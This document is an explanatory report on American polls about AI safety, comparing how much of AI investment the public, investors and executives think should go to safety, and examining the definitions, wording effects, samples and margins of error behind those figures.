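# Public preferences about spending on AI safety and what AI developers choose

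## What is being compared

AI safety spending is the money, computing power or staff time that an organisation uses mainly to prevent harm from AI systems. Most Americans want companies to spend a larger share of their AI investment on safety than most executives say their companies do. In July 2026, 64% of US adults told Just Capital, a nonprofit that polls the public about corporate behaviour, that companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment on safety. Of the executives it surveyed, 65% said their own company spends 5% or less.

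Both figures are percentages of people, not dollars, so they don't show the average share that the public wants companies to spend or the average share that companies do spend. The public also said what companies in general should do, while the executives estimated what one company does. How much the gap means depends on what each group understood by safety, which companies the executives came from, and what the 5% is a share of.

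### What counts as AI safety

Researchers define AI safety broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, has sections on testing AI systems, predicting their effects on society, specifying what a system is for and verifying that it works as specified. Another section covers assessing the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct it.

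Companies tend to think of AI safety in terms of their own business, so two companies could truthfully report "safety spending" and have almost no budget items in common. For *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), the nonprofit Just Capital interviewed the head of technology at a medical-device manufacturer, who said that safety investment had risen significantly from year to year. The example that followed was about how a firm that trains AI on the design documents for its best device secures those documents, and where they go. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers risks such as AI that finds critical software vulnerabilities at scale, loss of control, and the automation of AI research itself.

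Members of the public differ in the same way. Just Capital (2026) asked Americans who support a pause in AI development what they most wanted companies and governments to fix during it. Of these, 21% named data privacy and security, 20% named loss of control or harm caused by AI, 16% named the accuracy and reliability of outputs, and 23% named no specific concern.

Survey wording does not always make clear what counts as AI safety. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) defines "safety and security" as preventing accidents, misuse or other harmful consequences of AI systems, which could include nearly everything above. Respondents to the same survey ranked seven safety risks: misinformation, malicious use, inaccurate outputs, erosion of human oversight, poor data governance, data breaches and loss of control. Just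 Capital's list a few months earlier had five risks, including environmental impact. Gallup has asked about rules for "AI safety and data security" as a single item, so a person who cares only about data security can agree with it.

"Responsible AI" is an even broader label. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses it for practices that keep AI systems safe, fair and beneficial and make them work as intended. Its dimensions include transparency and privacy. The report also cites experiments in which training a model to do better on one of these dimensions consistently made it worse on others. A responsible-AI budget is therefore a poor measure of safety spending, since some of the money may reduce safety in the narrower sense.

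The boundary between safety work and work that makes AI more capable is also unclear. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions closely makes it both less likely to do harm and easier to sell. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that could support limits on the computing power companies use to improve AI. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a classification to track what really improves capabilities. They also wanted a definition that would hold up if companies reframed their activities to avoid the capabilities label, so they chose to err towards counting doubtful work as capabilities. A company that wants to report a large safety figure has an incentive to count the same work as safety. Applying the word "mainly" in the definition at the head of this section therefore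 still requires judgement, and figures from different sources are rarely based on the same boundary.

### Developers and deployers

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. A deployer is a company that uses AI built by others in its own business, such as a bank, a hospital group or the medical-device manufacturer above. Some companies are both.

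Deployers and developers have different things to spend on. A deployer can test a product before buying it, restrict what staff enter into it, check its outputs and keep a person in charge of important decisions. It has little say over how the developer trained the model, what dangerous abilities the model has, or whether the developer should have released it. Those decisions belong to a few firms and involve very large sums. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026 on compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. That was triple the 2025 figure.

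Surveys of executives mostly reach companies that use AI rather than develop it. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) surveyed 105 executives and board members who make strategic decisions about implementing AI in organisations of 500 or more employees. Some of them could work for frontier developers, but very few companies of that size develop frontier AI. If most of these executives put safety at 5% or less of AI investment, that is evidence about how American business uses AI. It doesn't show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind spends, even though much of the public's worry about losing control of AI concerns companies like these.

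### Wishes, opinions, reports and spending

Discussions of the gap often run together four quantities:

- what the public wants companies to spend on safety;
- what business leaders think a company ought to spend;
- what leaders say their own companies spend or plan to spend;
- what companies spend.

What companies plan to spend on AI safety, what they should spend, and what their executives believe they already spend are easily confused, even within a single series of surveys. In its 2025 report, Just Capital wrote that corporate leaders "plan to spend" between 1 and 5% of AI investment on safety, beside a chart of what companies "should spend". By mid-2026 it was describing the share that leaders consider appropriate. The July 2026 figure is for what executives believe their own companies already spend.

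Each gap has a different explanation. If leaders favour a lower share than the public does, the two groups disagree about the danger or about who should pay to reduce it. If a leader favours 10% but the company spends 2%, the board may be unwilling to approve the money or a competitor may be moving faster. If a company reports 5% but spends 2%, someone has miscounted, used a broad definition of safety spending, or exaggerated to make the company look better.

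Company spending is the hardest of the four to observe. Just Capital (2025) noted in its first results that the top AI developers and users had not publicly disclosed what they spent on safety. Insiders may not know either. The medical-device executive who described rising safety investment added, "I can't give you a percentage". Members of the public who say "more than 5%" mostly don't know the current figure, so their answer is better read as a wish for substantial effort than as a budget.

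Economists separate stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would pay, from revealed preferences, which are what people or firms choose when they have to give something up. The public's wish and the leaders' opinion are both stated preferences, and only actual spending is a revealed one. An executive's report about the company falls in between because it concerns behaviour but is still a survey answer, with no penalty for being wrong.

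Stated preferences about AI depend heavily on question framing, sampling methods and timing, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025). The review adds that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. It drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The vast majority of the public-opinion questions in the database ask what people know or believe. Far fewer concern behaviour, which is where a revealed preference would show up.

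Revealed preferences also need careful interpretation, because a choice shows what someone preferred among the available options, given the prices and the information they had. A customer who worries about AI may keep using a chatbot because no rival product is demonstrably safer. A company with a small safety budget may attach little importance to safety, or it may have few good projects to spend more on.

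### A share of what

A safety share is safety spending divided by a stated total, which might be all AI investment, research computing, research staff or the company's entire costs. The same activity can be a large share of one total and a tiny share of another, so the percentage is meaningless unless the total is given.

The size of a 5% share, for example, depends on which spending is counted. In its October 2025 release, Just Capital said that 5% of AI spending came to hundreds of billions of dollars. For 5% to reach even $100 billion, the total must be $2 trillion, which almost certainly includes data centres and chips. In its 2026 surveys, Just Capital instead gives safety spending as a percentage of total AI investment "excluding infrastructure". This exclusion may change little for a deployer that rents its AI by subscription, but it removes much of a frontier developer's budget, so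 5% of what remains is a far smaller sum.

The developers' own figures raise the same difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which breaks down the company's use of compute. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Soni, gave the safety share as about 6% of the compute used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, which lowers the safety share. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by Ghaffary for Bloomberg, reported that 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources", depending on the type of research, went to "safety monitoring". A reader could easily take this as a share of all Anthropic's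 compute, including the part that answers customers' questions. "Safety monitoring" is also narrower than the work Anthropic counted, which, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), included alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model) and evaluations.

The percentage spent on safety depends on which total it is measured against. Epoch AI divides AI companies' costs into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. It puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, and cites a figure of $4.1 billion for training models. If safety work took 6% of the training costs, that would be $246 million, or about 2.5% of total expenses. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies a share measured in one week of 2026 to 2025 spending and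 leaves out safety researchers' pay.

Leaving out pay matters a lot because safety research often needs less compute than training very large models, as Anthropic noted when it gave its figures. A company could have a tenth of its researchers working on safety and still use a much smaller share of its compute for it, so even an accurate figure for one share can't be used in place of the other.

### How the public could invest in safety

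People can "invest" in AI safety in at least three ways, and support for one does not establish support for another.

Some surveys ask whether people would accept slower or more expensive AI in exchange for safety. Gallup asked Americans whether the government should maintain safety rules even if that means AI capabilities develop more slowly, and Just Capital asked about policies that "may slow business innovation or increase cost". These questions don't specify how long the delay or how large the cost would be, so a respondent may be imagining a delay of a month or of ten years, or a cost that somebody else will pay.

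People can also pay for AI safety directly, through taxes that fund public research and inspection or through donations to organisations that do safety work. Researchers can ask respondents whether they would pay a specific sum, and use the answers to estimate willingness to pay, which is the most a person would pay for a given reduction in risk. Asking about a specific sum is closer to a real choice than asking a general question, though people tend to promise more when the payment is hypothetical.

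People can also want companies to pay, as the 64% in July 2026 did. The money must then come from shareholders as lower profits, from customers as higher prices, or from other things the company would have bought. A question about what share a company should spend doesn't mention these costs, so a respondent can choose a high share without considering them. That respondent might also refuse to pay an extra dollar a month for a safer chatbot without contradicting themselves.

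A company's choice can differ from what the public wants because the company pays for its safety work, while much of the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its owners. Economists call this an externality. The company's leaders also answer to investors who, as Just Capital puts it, "want speed and measurable returns", and the leaders may judge the danger to be smaller than the public does.

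## Opinion polls on safety, speed and competition

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether safety should come before other aims in AI, and most people say yes. The questions differ a lot in what respondents give up by choosing safety. Some involve no tradeoff, others set safety against the speed of AI development or America's lead over other countries, and very few involve money.

### Questions in which safety costs nothing

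Some of the largest majorities come from questions that mention no drawbacks. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US nonprofit, put three statements to likely voters. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The off-switch statement did not specify a mechanism, so respondents had no drawbacks to weigh.

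Ratings of importance have the same weakness, because they rank aims roughly without making respondents choose between them. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

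*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey by RAND, a research institute, that asked 2,000 adults to rate two aims out of ten. Of the respondents, 78% gave six or more to monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems, and 72% gave six or more to American leadership in AI. At least half must therefore have given both aims six or more, and the ratings don't show which aim they would drop if they had to.

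### Questions that trade safety against speed

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological competitiveness, asked people whether the government should keep AI safety rules even if development slowed, or put speed first even if that meant reducing the rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

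The Quinnipiac University Poll asked a similar question in September 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. The poll also offered four views on what American AI companies should do. Of those surveyed, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to speed up, according to the news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

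Slower AI is a sacrifice only for people who want AI to move quickly, and most Americans don't. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents to the AP-NORC poll, conducted in the same week as Quinnipiac's, said AI was developing too quickly. These people would welcome a slowdown anyway, so their support for it is weak evidence of what they would give up for safety. Better evidence comes from people who are content with the pace, or want it faster, and still choose safety. If the two polls describe the same population, the difference between Quinnipiac's 86% and AP-NORC's 64% implies that at least a fifth of adults are in this group, though the estimate is rough because it combines two samples and two questions.

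Just Capital's poll of August 2026 looked more closely at the costs. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72% of adults supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully, half of them strongly. The question treats a pause and a slowdown as one option, although Quinnipiac's results suggest that many more people want the second than the first. Respondents also rated five possible downsides of a pause:

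- 40% said it would be a major problem if the US lost technological or military dominance;
- 35% said the same about the difficulty of getting international companies to cooperate;
- 33% about more competition from Chinese models;
- 30% about job losses at AI companies and among the people who build their infrastructure;
- 26% about a broader economic downturn.

Most people did not see any one of these downsides as a major problem. They may be willing to accept them, or they may doubt that a pause would cause them. People who use AI every day were more worried than average about all five downsides and also more likely to support a pause (78%), which suggests that at least some supporters had the downsides in mind.

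### Questions about the national lead

Opponents of AI regulation in the US often argue that rules would let China overtake the country. Reuters and Ipsos tested the appeal of this argument in September 2026 by asking Americans whether safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the rest of the world was more important for the country. Safe and responsible development was chosen by 73% and staying ahead by 23%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The question did not say that choosing safety would mean losing the lead, so respondents could choose it and still believe that the US would stay ahead.

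*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, who preferred rules even when told that the country might lose its lead in AI development. An AI Policy Institute poll in June 2024 asked voters to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. However, the description of that approach included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried about China could have chosen it for that reason.

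Many people want both AI safety and a US lead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of adults must hold that view and also want to keep the safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, notes that it is unclear how respondents would rank safety against staying ahead.

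### Questions about money

None of these polls asked people to pay anything, and no prominent US poll seems to have asked whether taxpayers should fund research on AI safety. The closest question is from 2024, when Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters about spending nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money on AI research and development in general. Three in five were opposed, including 54% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans (*A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn’t Fund AI Innovation*). Some of them may have objected to subsidising a rich industry but would have supported safety research, while others may object to any new spending on AI, and the poll didn't separate the two groups.

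Pollsters have also asked about public institutions, but without mentioning a budget, so the results don't show how large an office people would fund. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute found that 56% of Americans wanted Congress to authorise the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that then tested advanced models. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were in favour, with many in both parties unsure. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, about two-thirds of each party wanted Congress to authorise the federal AI testing office.

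| Poll | When | Sample | What the respondent gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | 2025 | Nationally representative US adults | Speed | 80% keep safety rules, 9% develop quickly |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Nothing | 86% want an off switch, 6% disagree |
| Just Capital | 18 August 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Speed | 72% support pausing or slowing |
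| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Priority for the national lead | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Speed | 86% support independent standards, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Nothing | 64% say AI is developing too quickly, 8% too slowly |

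### How wording moves the results

The AI Policy Institute published a test of its own wording, which asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. Part of that range reflects real differences between policies, because support was lowest for national-security testing and highest for mandatory safety standards. Support also depended on the alternative offered. Mandatory standards beat "no regulation", which few people defend, by 78% to 8%, whereas required government review beat voluntary review by only 65% to 22%.

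The institute's question about local data centres is a cleaner test because the wording of the ban option stayed the same. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. When the alternative included safety requirements and job protections, 38% did. Support for banning more powerful AI systems varied even more, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory standards.

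Leaving out a middle option can have a similar effect. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, just under two-thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In Quinnipiac's poll, only 30% wanted to stop development, probably in large part because respondents could choose to slow it down instead.

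Agree/disagree questions tend to inflate support because some respondents agree with whatever statement they hear. All three of the AI Policy Institute's agree/disagree statements got more support than any policy in its forced-choice questions, which ask respondents to pick one of two policies. The statements were also harder to object to, so the format explains only part of the difference.

Other questions give only one side of an argument. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), the polling company Verasight asked a question in August 2025 that began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause" and did not mention the experts who oppose one. About 67% were in favour. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the advocacy group Demand Progress asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years,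 and gave weapons and the blackmail of users as examples. 63% said yes, but a person could give the same answer about almost any powerful technology and still oppose new rules.

Offering a "not sure" option seems to shrink mostly the side that favours speed. In May 2026, 80% of voters wanted regulation to put protecting the public first, 19% wanted it to promote innovation and almost none were undecided, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of likely voters, included a "not sure" option, and 76% prioritised safety, 12% prioritised innovation and 11% were not sure. Questions about pace show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% saying "too quickly", almost exactly AP-NORC's figure, but 16% were not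 sure, and fewer than in AP-NORC's poll chose "about right" or "too slowly".

Uncertainty can also lower measured support for safety. When Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the remaining third were unsure or did not answer. In the same month, 77% chose slowing or stopping from Quinnipiac's four options. Perhaps a fifth of Americans will choose a slowdown from a list without having a firm opinion about it.

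### Sponsors and samples

Several of the polls come from organisations with an advocacy or commercial interest in the subject. TIME describes the AI Policy Institute as a nonprofit that advocates more caution in AI development. Just Capital sells companies a product that compares their disclosures with public expectations, so it has a commercial interest in those expectations. Sponsors choose which questions to ask and which results to put in the headline. Dreksler and colleagues give an example from a British government survey, in which 28% said AI had more risks than benefits, 14% said the opposite, and 43% said the risks and benefits were equal. Quoting only the first two figures makes pessimists look twice as common as optimists and leaves out the largest group.

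Sponsorship does not explain the overall direction of the results, though. Gallup, Quinnipiac, Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos do not campaign for AI safety, and their polls find majorities about as large as those in the advocacy groups' polls.

Another problem is that the AI Policy Institute and Just Capital used opt-in panels of volunteers who answer online surveys. AP-NORC and Pew recruit people at random, so everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the AI opinion surveys for which they had sampling data used such probability samples, while 43% recruited people online and did not adjust the results to match the population.

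Pollsters can weight an opt-in sample to match the country on age, education or past vote, but they can't correct for differences they haven't measured, such as how much time volunteers spend online. For this reason Just Capital gives no margin of error. The AI Policy Institute gives one of 4.2 points, but that covers only chance variation, not bias in who volunteers. The institute also cites a 2023 check in which the polling company YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar answers. YouGov relies on volunteers too, so this is weaker evidence than agreement with a random sample would be.

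The two kinds of panel give broadly similar results on the pace of AI. A YouGov poll in May 2026 found 71% saying that AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026), compared with 63% from Pew and 64% from AP-NORC. Some of this difference may come from wording or timing. It matters for tracking trends but is far too small to change the finding that a majority holds this view.

### Liking AI and wanting it slower

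Polls about AI in everyday life are much more evenly balanced. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% thought it would make life worse. Polling for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, found that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39% expected it to be more harmful. Other results are more negative. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that more people than in past years think AI does more harm than good.

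The positive answers are compatible with wanting more safety, because someone can find a chatbot useful and still worry about what more powerful systems will do or who will control them. In the Wisconsin survey, 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 52% that it would have valuable ones, so some people must have expected both. In Gallup's survey, 30% of the people who wanted to keep safety rules said they trusted AI to make fair decisions.

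Just Capital's results suggest a further reason, which is that people who rely on a product have more to gain from its being safe. Among daily users, 72% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, compared with 55% of all adults. This may not hold for every kind of user, since 56% of those who favoured speed in Gallup's survey trusted AI, a much higher share than among those who favoured rules.

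### Broad agreement without an amount

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favor safety rules. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules, and in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% and 77% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The parties differed more on pace in AP-NORC's poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. By then President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, which may have influenced some Republicans.

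Differences by age are less consistent. Fox News found that 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public before innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people aged 60 or older.

In August 2023, 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to an AI Policy Institute poll reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In 2024, a University of Maryland survey found 77% support for letting the government audit AI programs in use, and support was 78% when the university repeated the question.

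These polls don't measure how much people would spend. A policy with 86% support may even matter less to each supporter than one with 60% support. To get an amount, a pollster has to put numbers in the question, as Just Capital did when it asked about companies' safety spending.

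## Surveys that ask the public, investors and executives the same question

Every quarter since the fall of 2025, Just Capital has asked American adults, professional investors and business executives what percentage of companies' AI investment should go to safety. Because all three groups answer the same question, the survey is the most direct measure of the gap between the views of the public and those of business leaders.

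The survey is good evidence that Americans with some interest in AI want companies to spend a larger share on safety than executives of large companies think they should. The size of the difference is uncertain because the published answers show only whether people chose more than 5%. The survey also provides little evidence about frontier developers, since most of the executives work for deployers.

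### The four waves

The Harris Poll surveyed the public online. Gerson Lehrman Group, which sells access to expert consultants, supplied the executives and board members, all from organisations with 500 or more employees. Only around half of the "investors" managed money for institutions, and the rest were mostly analysts. In the first wave, Just Capital also ran six focus groups with a total of 36 Americans and interviewed eight executives.

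| Wave | Public choosing more than 5% | Investors choosing more than 5% | Executives choosing up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | about 50% of 2,052 | 57% of 98 | 59% of 111 |
| January 2026 | 59% of 1,000 | 49% of 100 | 66% of 103 |
| April 2026 | 59% of 1,000 | 56% of 102 | 54% of 105 |
| July 2026 | 64% of 1,000 | 56% of 128 | 65% of 104 (what their own companies spend) |

The fall figures for the public and executives come from CNBC's *AI’s potential excites executives and investors, but general public remains skeptical* (2025). The investors' figure comes from Just Capital's report on the January wave.

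The table follows Just Capital in comparing the share of the public above the 5% line with the share of executives below it, but the gap is clearer when both shares are measured above the line. In January, 59% of the public and 30% of the executives chose more than 5%, a gap of 29 percentage points. In April, at most 46% of the executives chose more than 5%, so the gap was at least 13 points. Investors split almost evenly in January, which put them between the other two groups.

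In January, 25% of the public chose a share of up to 5% and hardly anyone chose zero, which leaves about 15% who gave no share. Among those who gave one, about seven in ten wanted more than 5%, compared with three in ten executives.

Just Capital is not always consistent about whether a figure includes exactly 5%. In its first report, it wrote on one page that the public and investors want "5% or more" and on another that they want "more than 5%". The difference matters because 5% is a round number that many people would pick. In its release on the July results, Just Capital wrote that 22% of executives reported spending "5%" on safety. This almost certainly means more than 5%, because the 65% who reported 5% or less already include anyone at exactly 5%. The other 13% presumably didn't know or didn't answer. In January, when executives were asked what companies should spend, only 2 or 3%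 didn't give a share, so some executives seem to have an opinion about what companies should spend on safety without knowing what their own company spends.

### Should spend, plan to spend and do spend

Just Capital mixed opinions with plans in the first wave, and this carried over into the news coverage. CNBC wrote that 59% of executives thought companies should spend up to 5%, while Quartz wrote that most executives planned to spend 1% to 5%, which matches Just Capital's press release, *Research Reveals Key Insights on Responsible Corporate AI Deployment*.

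Organisations can spend much less on AI than they planned. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed senior leaders at organisations that invest in AI. A year earlier, 35% had expected to be spending $10 million or more on AI by the time of the survey, but only 23% were. Similarly, 18% had expected AI to take up at least half of their total budget, but it did for only 3%. These figures cover all AI spending, so they don't show that companies miss their safety targets. But if a company's AI budget falls short of its plan, it can give safety the promised percentage of that budget and still spend much less on safety than it planned.

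The gap was wider in July (64% against 22%) than in January (59% against 30%). The executives' July answers were about their own companies' current spending, so the wider gap doesn't show that opinions have moved further apart.

In January, 30% of executives thought companies should spend more than 5%, and in July, 22% said their own companies did. With samples this small, the 8-point difference could easily be chance. If the two samples are alike, executives report spending roughly what they think appropriate. Most of the gap between what the public wants and what companies spend would then come from disagreement about the right amount, more than from executives who want to spend more and can't. To test this properly, Just Capital would need to ask the same executives both questions and publish both answers.

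Excluding infrastructure after the first wave may also have changed the answers. Suppose a company spends $100 million on AI, including $60 million on infrastructure. Spending 5% on safety would take $5 million if infrastructure counts and $2 million if it doesn't. Anyone with a fixed sum in mind should name a higher percentage when infrastructure is excluded. The public's figure rose from about half to 59%, but the executives' figure fell slightly. Probably few members of the public did this arithmetic, and the public sample changed at the same time.

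### About a hundred executives, mostly at deployers

Answers to another question in the survey also suggest that few of these executives work for frontier developers. Just Capital asked how far their organisations had got in adopting AI. In January, 17% were at the awareness or experimentation stage, 35% were in early adoption and 23% were integrating AI into their work. Only 24% had reached the later stages, in which AI measurably improves productivity or changes the business. These stages make little sense for a company like OpenAI, whose business is AI.

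A gap between the public and companies that deploy AI still matters, because in July the public held these companies and AI developers nearly equally responsible for AI safety, according to Just Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern* (2026).

The executives surveyed may not be typical even of executives at companies that deploy AI. People who sign up to advise Gerson Lehrman's clients may differ from other executives, and Just Capital describes weighting only for the public sample. The mix of job titles also changed. Chief executives, finance chiefs and others in the C-suite made up 82% of the sample in the first two waves, 71% in April and 63% in July. The rest were board members or other senior executives, who may know either less or more about budgets.

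Even a perfectly random sample of about 100 people gives only a rough percentage. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For the 66% of 103 executives in January, this is 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 103), which is about 0.09, or 9 points. The true figure among executives of this kind could be anywhere from 57% to 75%. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, at 9.8 points for 100 people. For 1,000 adults it is about 3 points.

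In April, 54% of executives chose up to 5%, with a range of 44% to 64%, so they may not have been a majority. In every wave, the investors who wanted more than 5% may not have been a majority either.

Changes between waves are even less certain, because both samples have sampling error. For two samples of about 100, the margin of error on a change is 13 or 14 points. The executives' drop from 66% to 54% between January and April is within that margin, and so is the investors' drop from 57% to 49% in the previous wave, which Just Capital called "a modest but real recalibration". By April the investors were back at 56%.

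Investors' concern about safety followed the same pattern, falling from 62% to 50% and then returning to 62%. Just Capital attributed the fall to strong markets for AI companies and the recovery to a series of alarming events, including Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model it judged too dangerous to release. That may be right, but samples of this size can also produce such swings by chance.

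The gap between the public and the executives is too large to explain this way. In January it was 29 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so it was probably at least 20. In April it was at least 13 points, with a margin of about 10. These margins account only for chance, not for any bias in who agreed to take part.

### Changes in the public and investor samples

The first wave sampled all US adults. From January, people could take part only if they used AI or had some interest in using or learning about it. Just Capital reports that 72% of people qualified in January and 80% in April. It warns readers that differences from the first wave indicate direction only.

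The January figure for all adults could be anywhere from 42% (0.72 × 59%), if none of the people left out would have chosen more than 5%, to 70%, if all of them would have. The same calculation for April gives 47% to 67%. The 2026 waves alone therefore don't prove that a majority of all adults want more than 5%.

Neither extreme is likely. Some people who avoid AI distrust it and might want companies to spend heavily on safety, while others would have no opinion about a company's budget. The first wave included these people, and about half of its sample chose more than 5%. January's figure for all adults would also have been about half if roughly a quarter of the excluded people had chosen more than 5%. The apparent rise from half to 59% could therefore have happened without anyone changing their mind. The later rise to 64% is slightly more than chance would explain, if the sample and the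 wording stayed the same.

The January gap between the public and executives narrows but remains under assumptions chosen to shrink it. Subtracting 3 points from the public's 59% for sampling error, and assuming that nobody among the excluded people wanted more than 5%, leaves 40% of all adults. Adding 9 points to the executives' 30% gives 39%. The April gap would not remain under the same assumptions, because the public's lowest possible figure is only about level with the executives' highest, even before any allowance for error.

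The change in the investor sample seems to have mattered less. The investors in the first wave had registered for an annual conference of the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York charity, and chose to answer a survey before the event. NewtonX, a market research company, recruited the later samples from verified professionals. In the first wave, 57% of investors wanted more than 5% for safety, almost the same as the 56% of NewtonX's investors in April and July, even though people who attend a charity's conference might be unusually keen on spending for social purposes.

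### What a line at 5% hides

The published answers are grouped into three bands: nothing, up to 5%, and more than 5%. The top band includes both people who want 6% and people who want 50%, so readers can learn very little about averages from these bands.

The published January figures, for example, fit either a small or a large gap between the public and the executives. If everyone in the middle band meant 5% and everyone in the top band meant 6%, the average would be about 5.6% for the public and 5.2% for the executives. If the public instead meant 5% and 30% while the executives meant 1% and 6%, the averages would be about 22% for the public and 2.5% for the executives.

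Just Capital may have more detailed answers. In its first report, it said the public expected companies to spend more than 10% of their AI budgets on workers displaced by AI, so that question, at least, probably had an option above 10%. Publishing the full set of answers on safety would show which of the two cases is closer to the truth.

Bands can also influence people's answers. Respondents who have no figure in mind tend to take the options as a guide to what is normal, and many choose one near the middle. If the options were 0%, 1–5%, 6–10%, 11–20% and over 20%, a person who picked the middle one would count as wanting more than 5%. If they were 0%, under 1%, 1–2%, 3–5% and over 5%, the same person would count as wanting less than 5%. An executive who has seen an AI budget needs this hint less than a member of the public does, so the bands could create part of the gap between the two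 groups. A pollster could measure the effect by showing different bands to random halves of the sample, or by asking for a number with no bands.

Another difficulty is that the groups worried about different risks. In the first wave, respondents ranked five AI safety risks, and 65% of executives and 66% of investors put disinformation in their top two. Loss of control was in the top two for 21% of executives and 12% of investors. Among the public, four of the risks, including loss of control, were each in the top two for about 43% of respondents.

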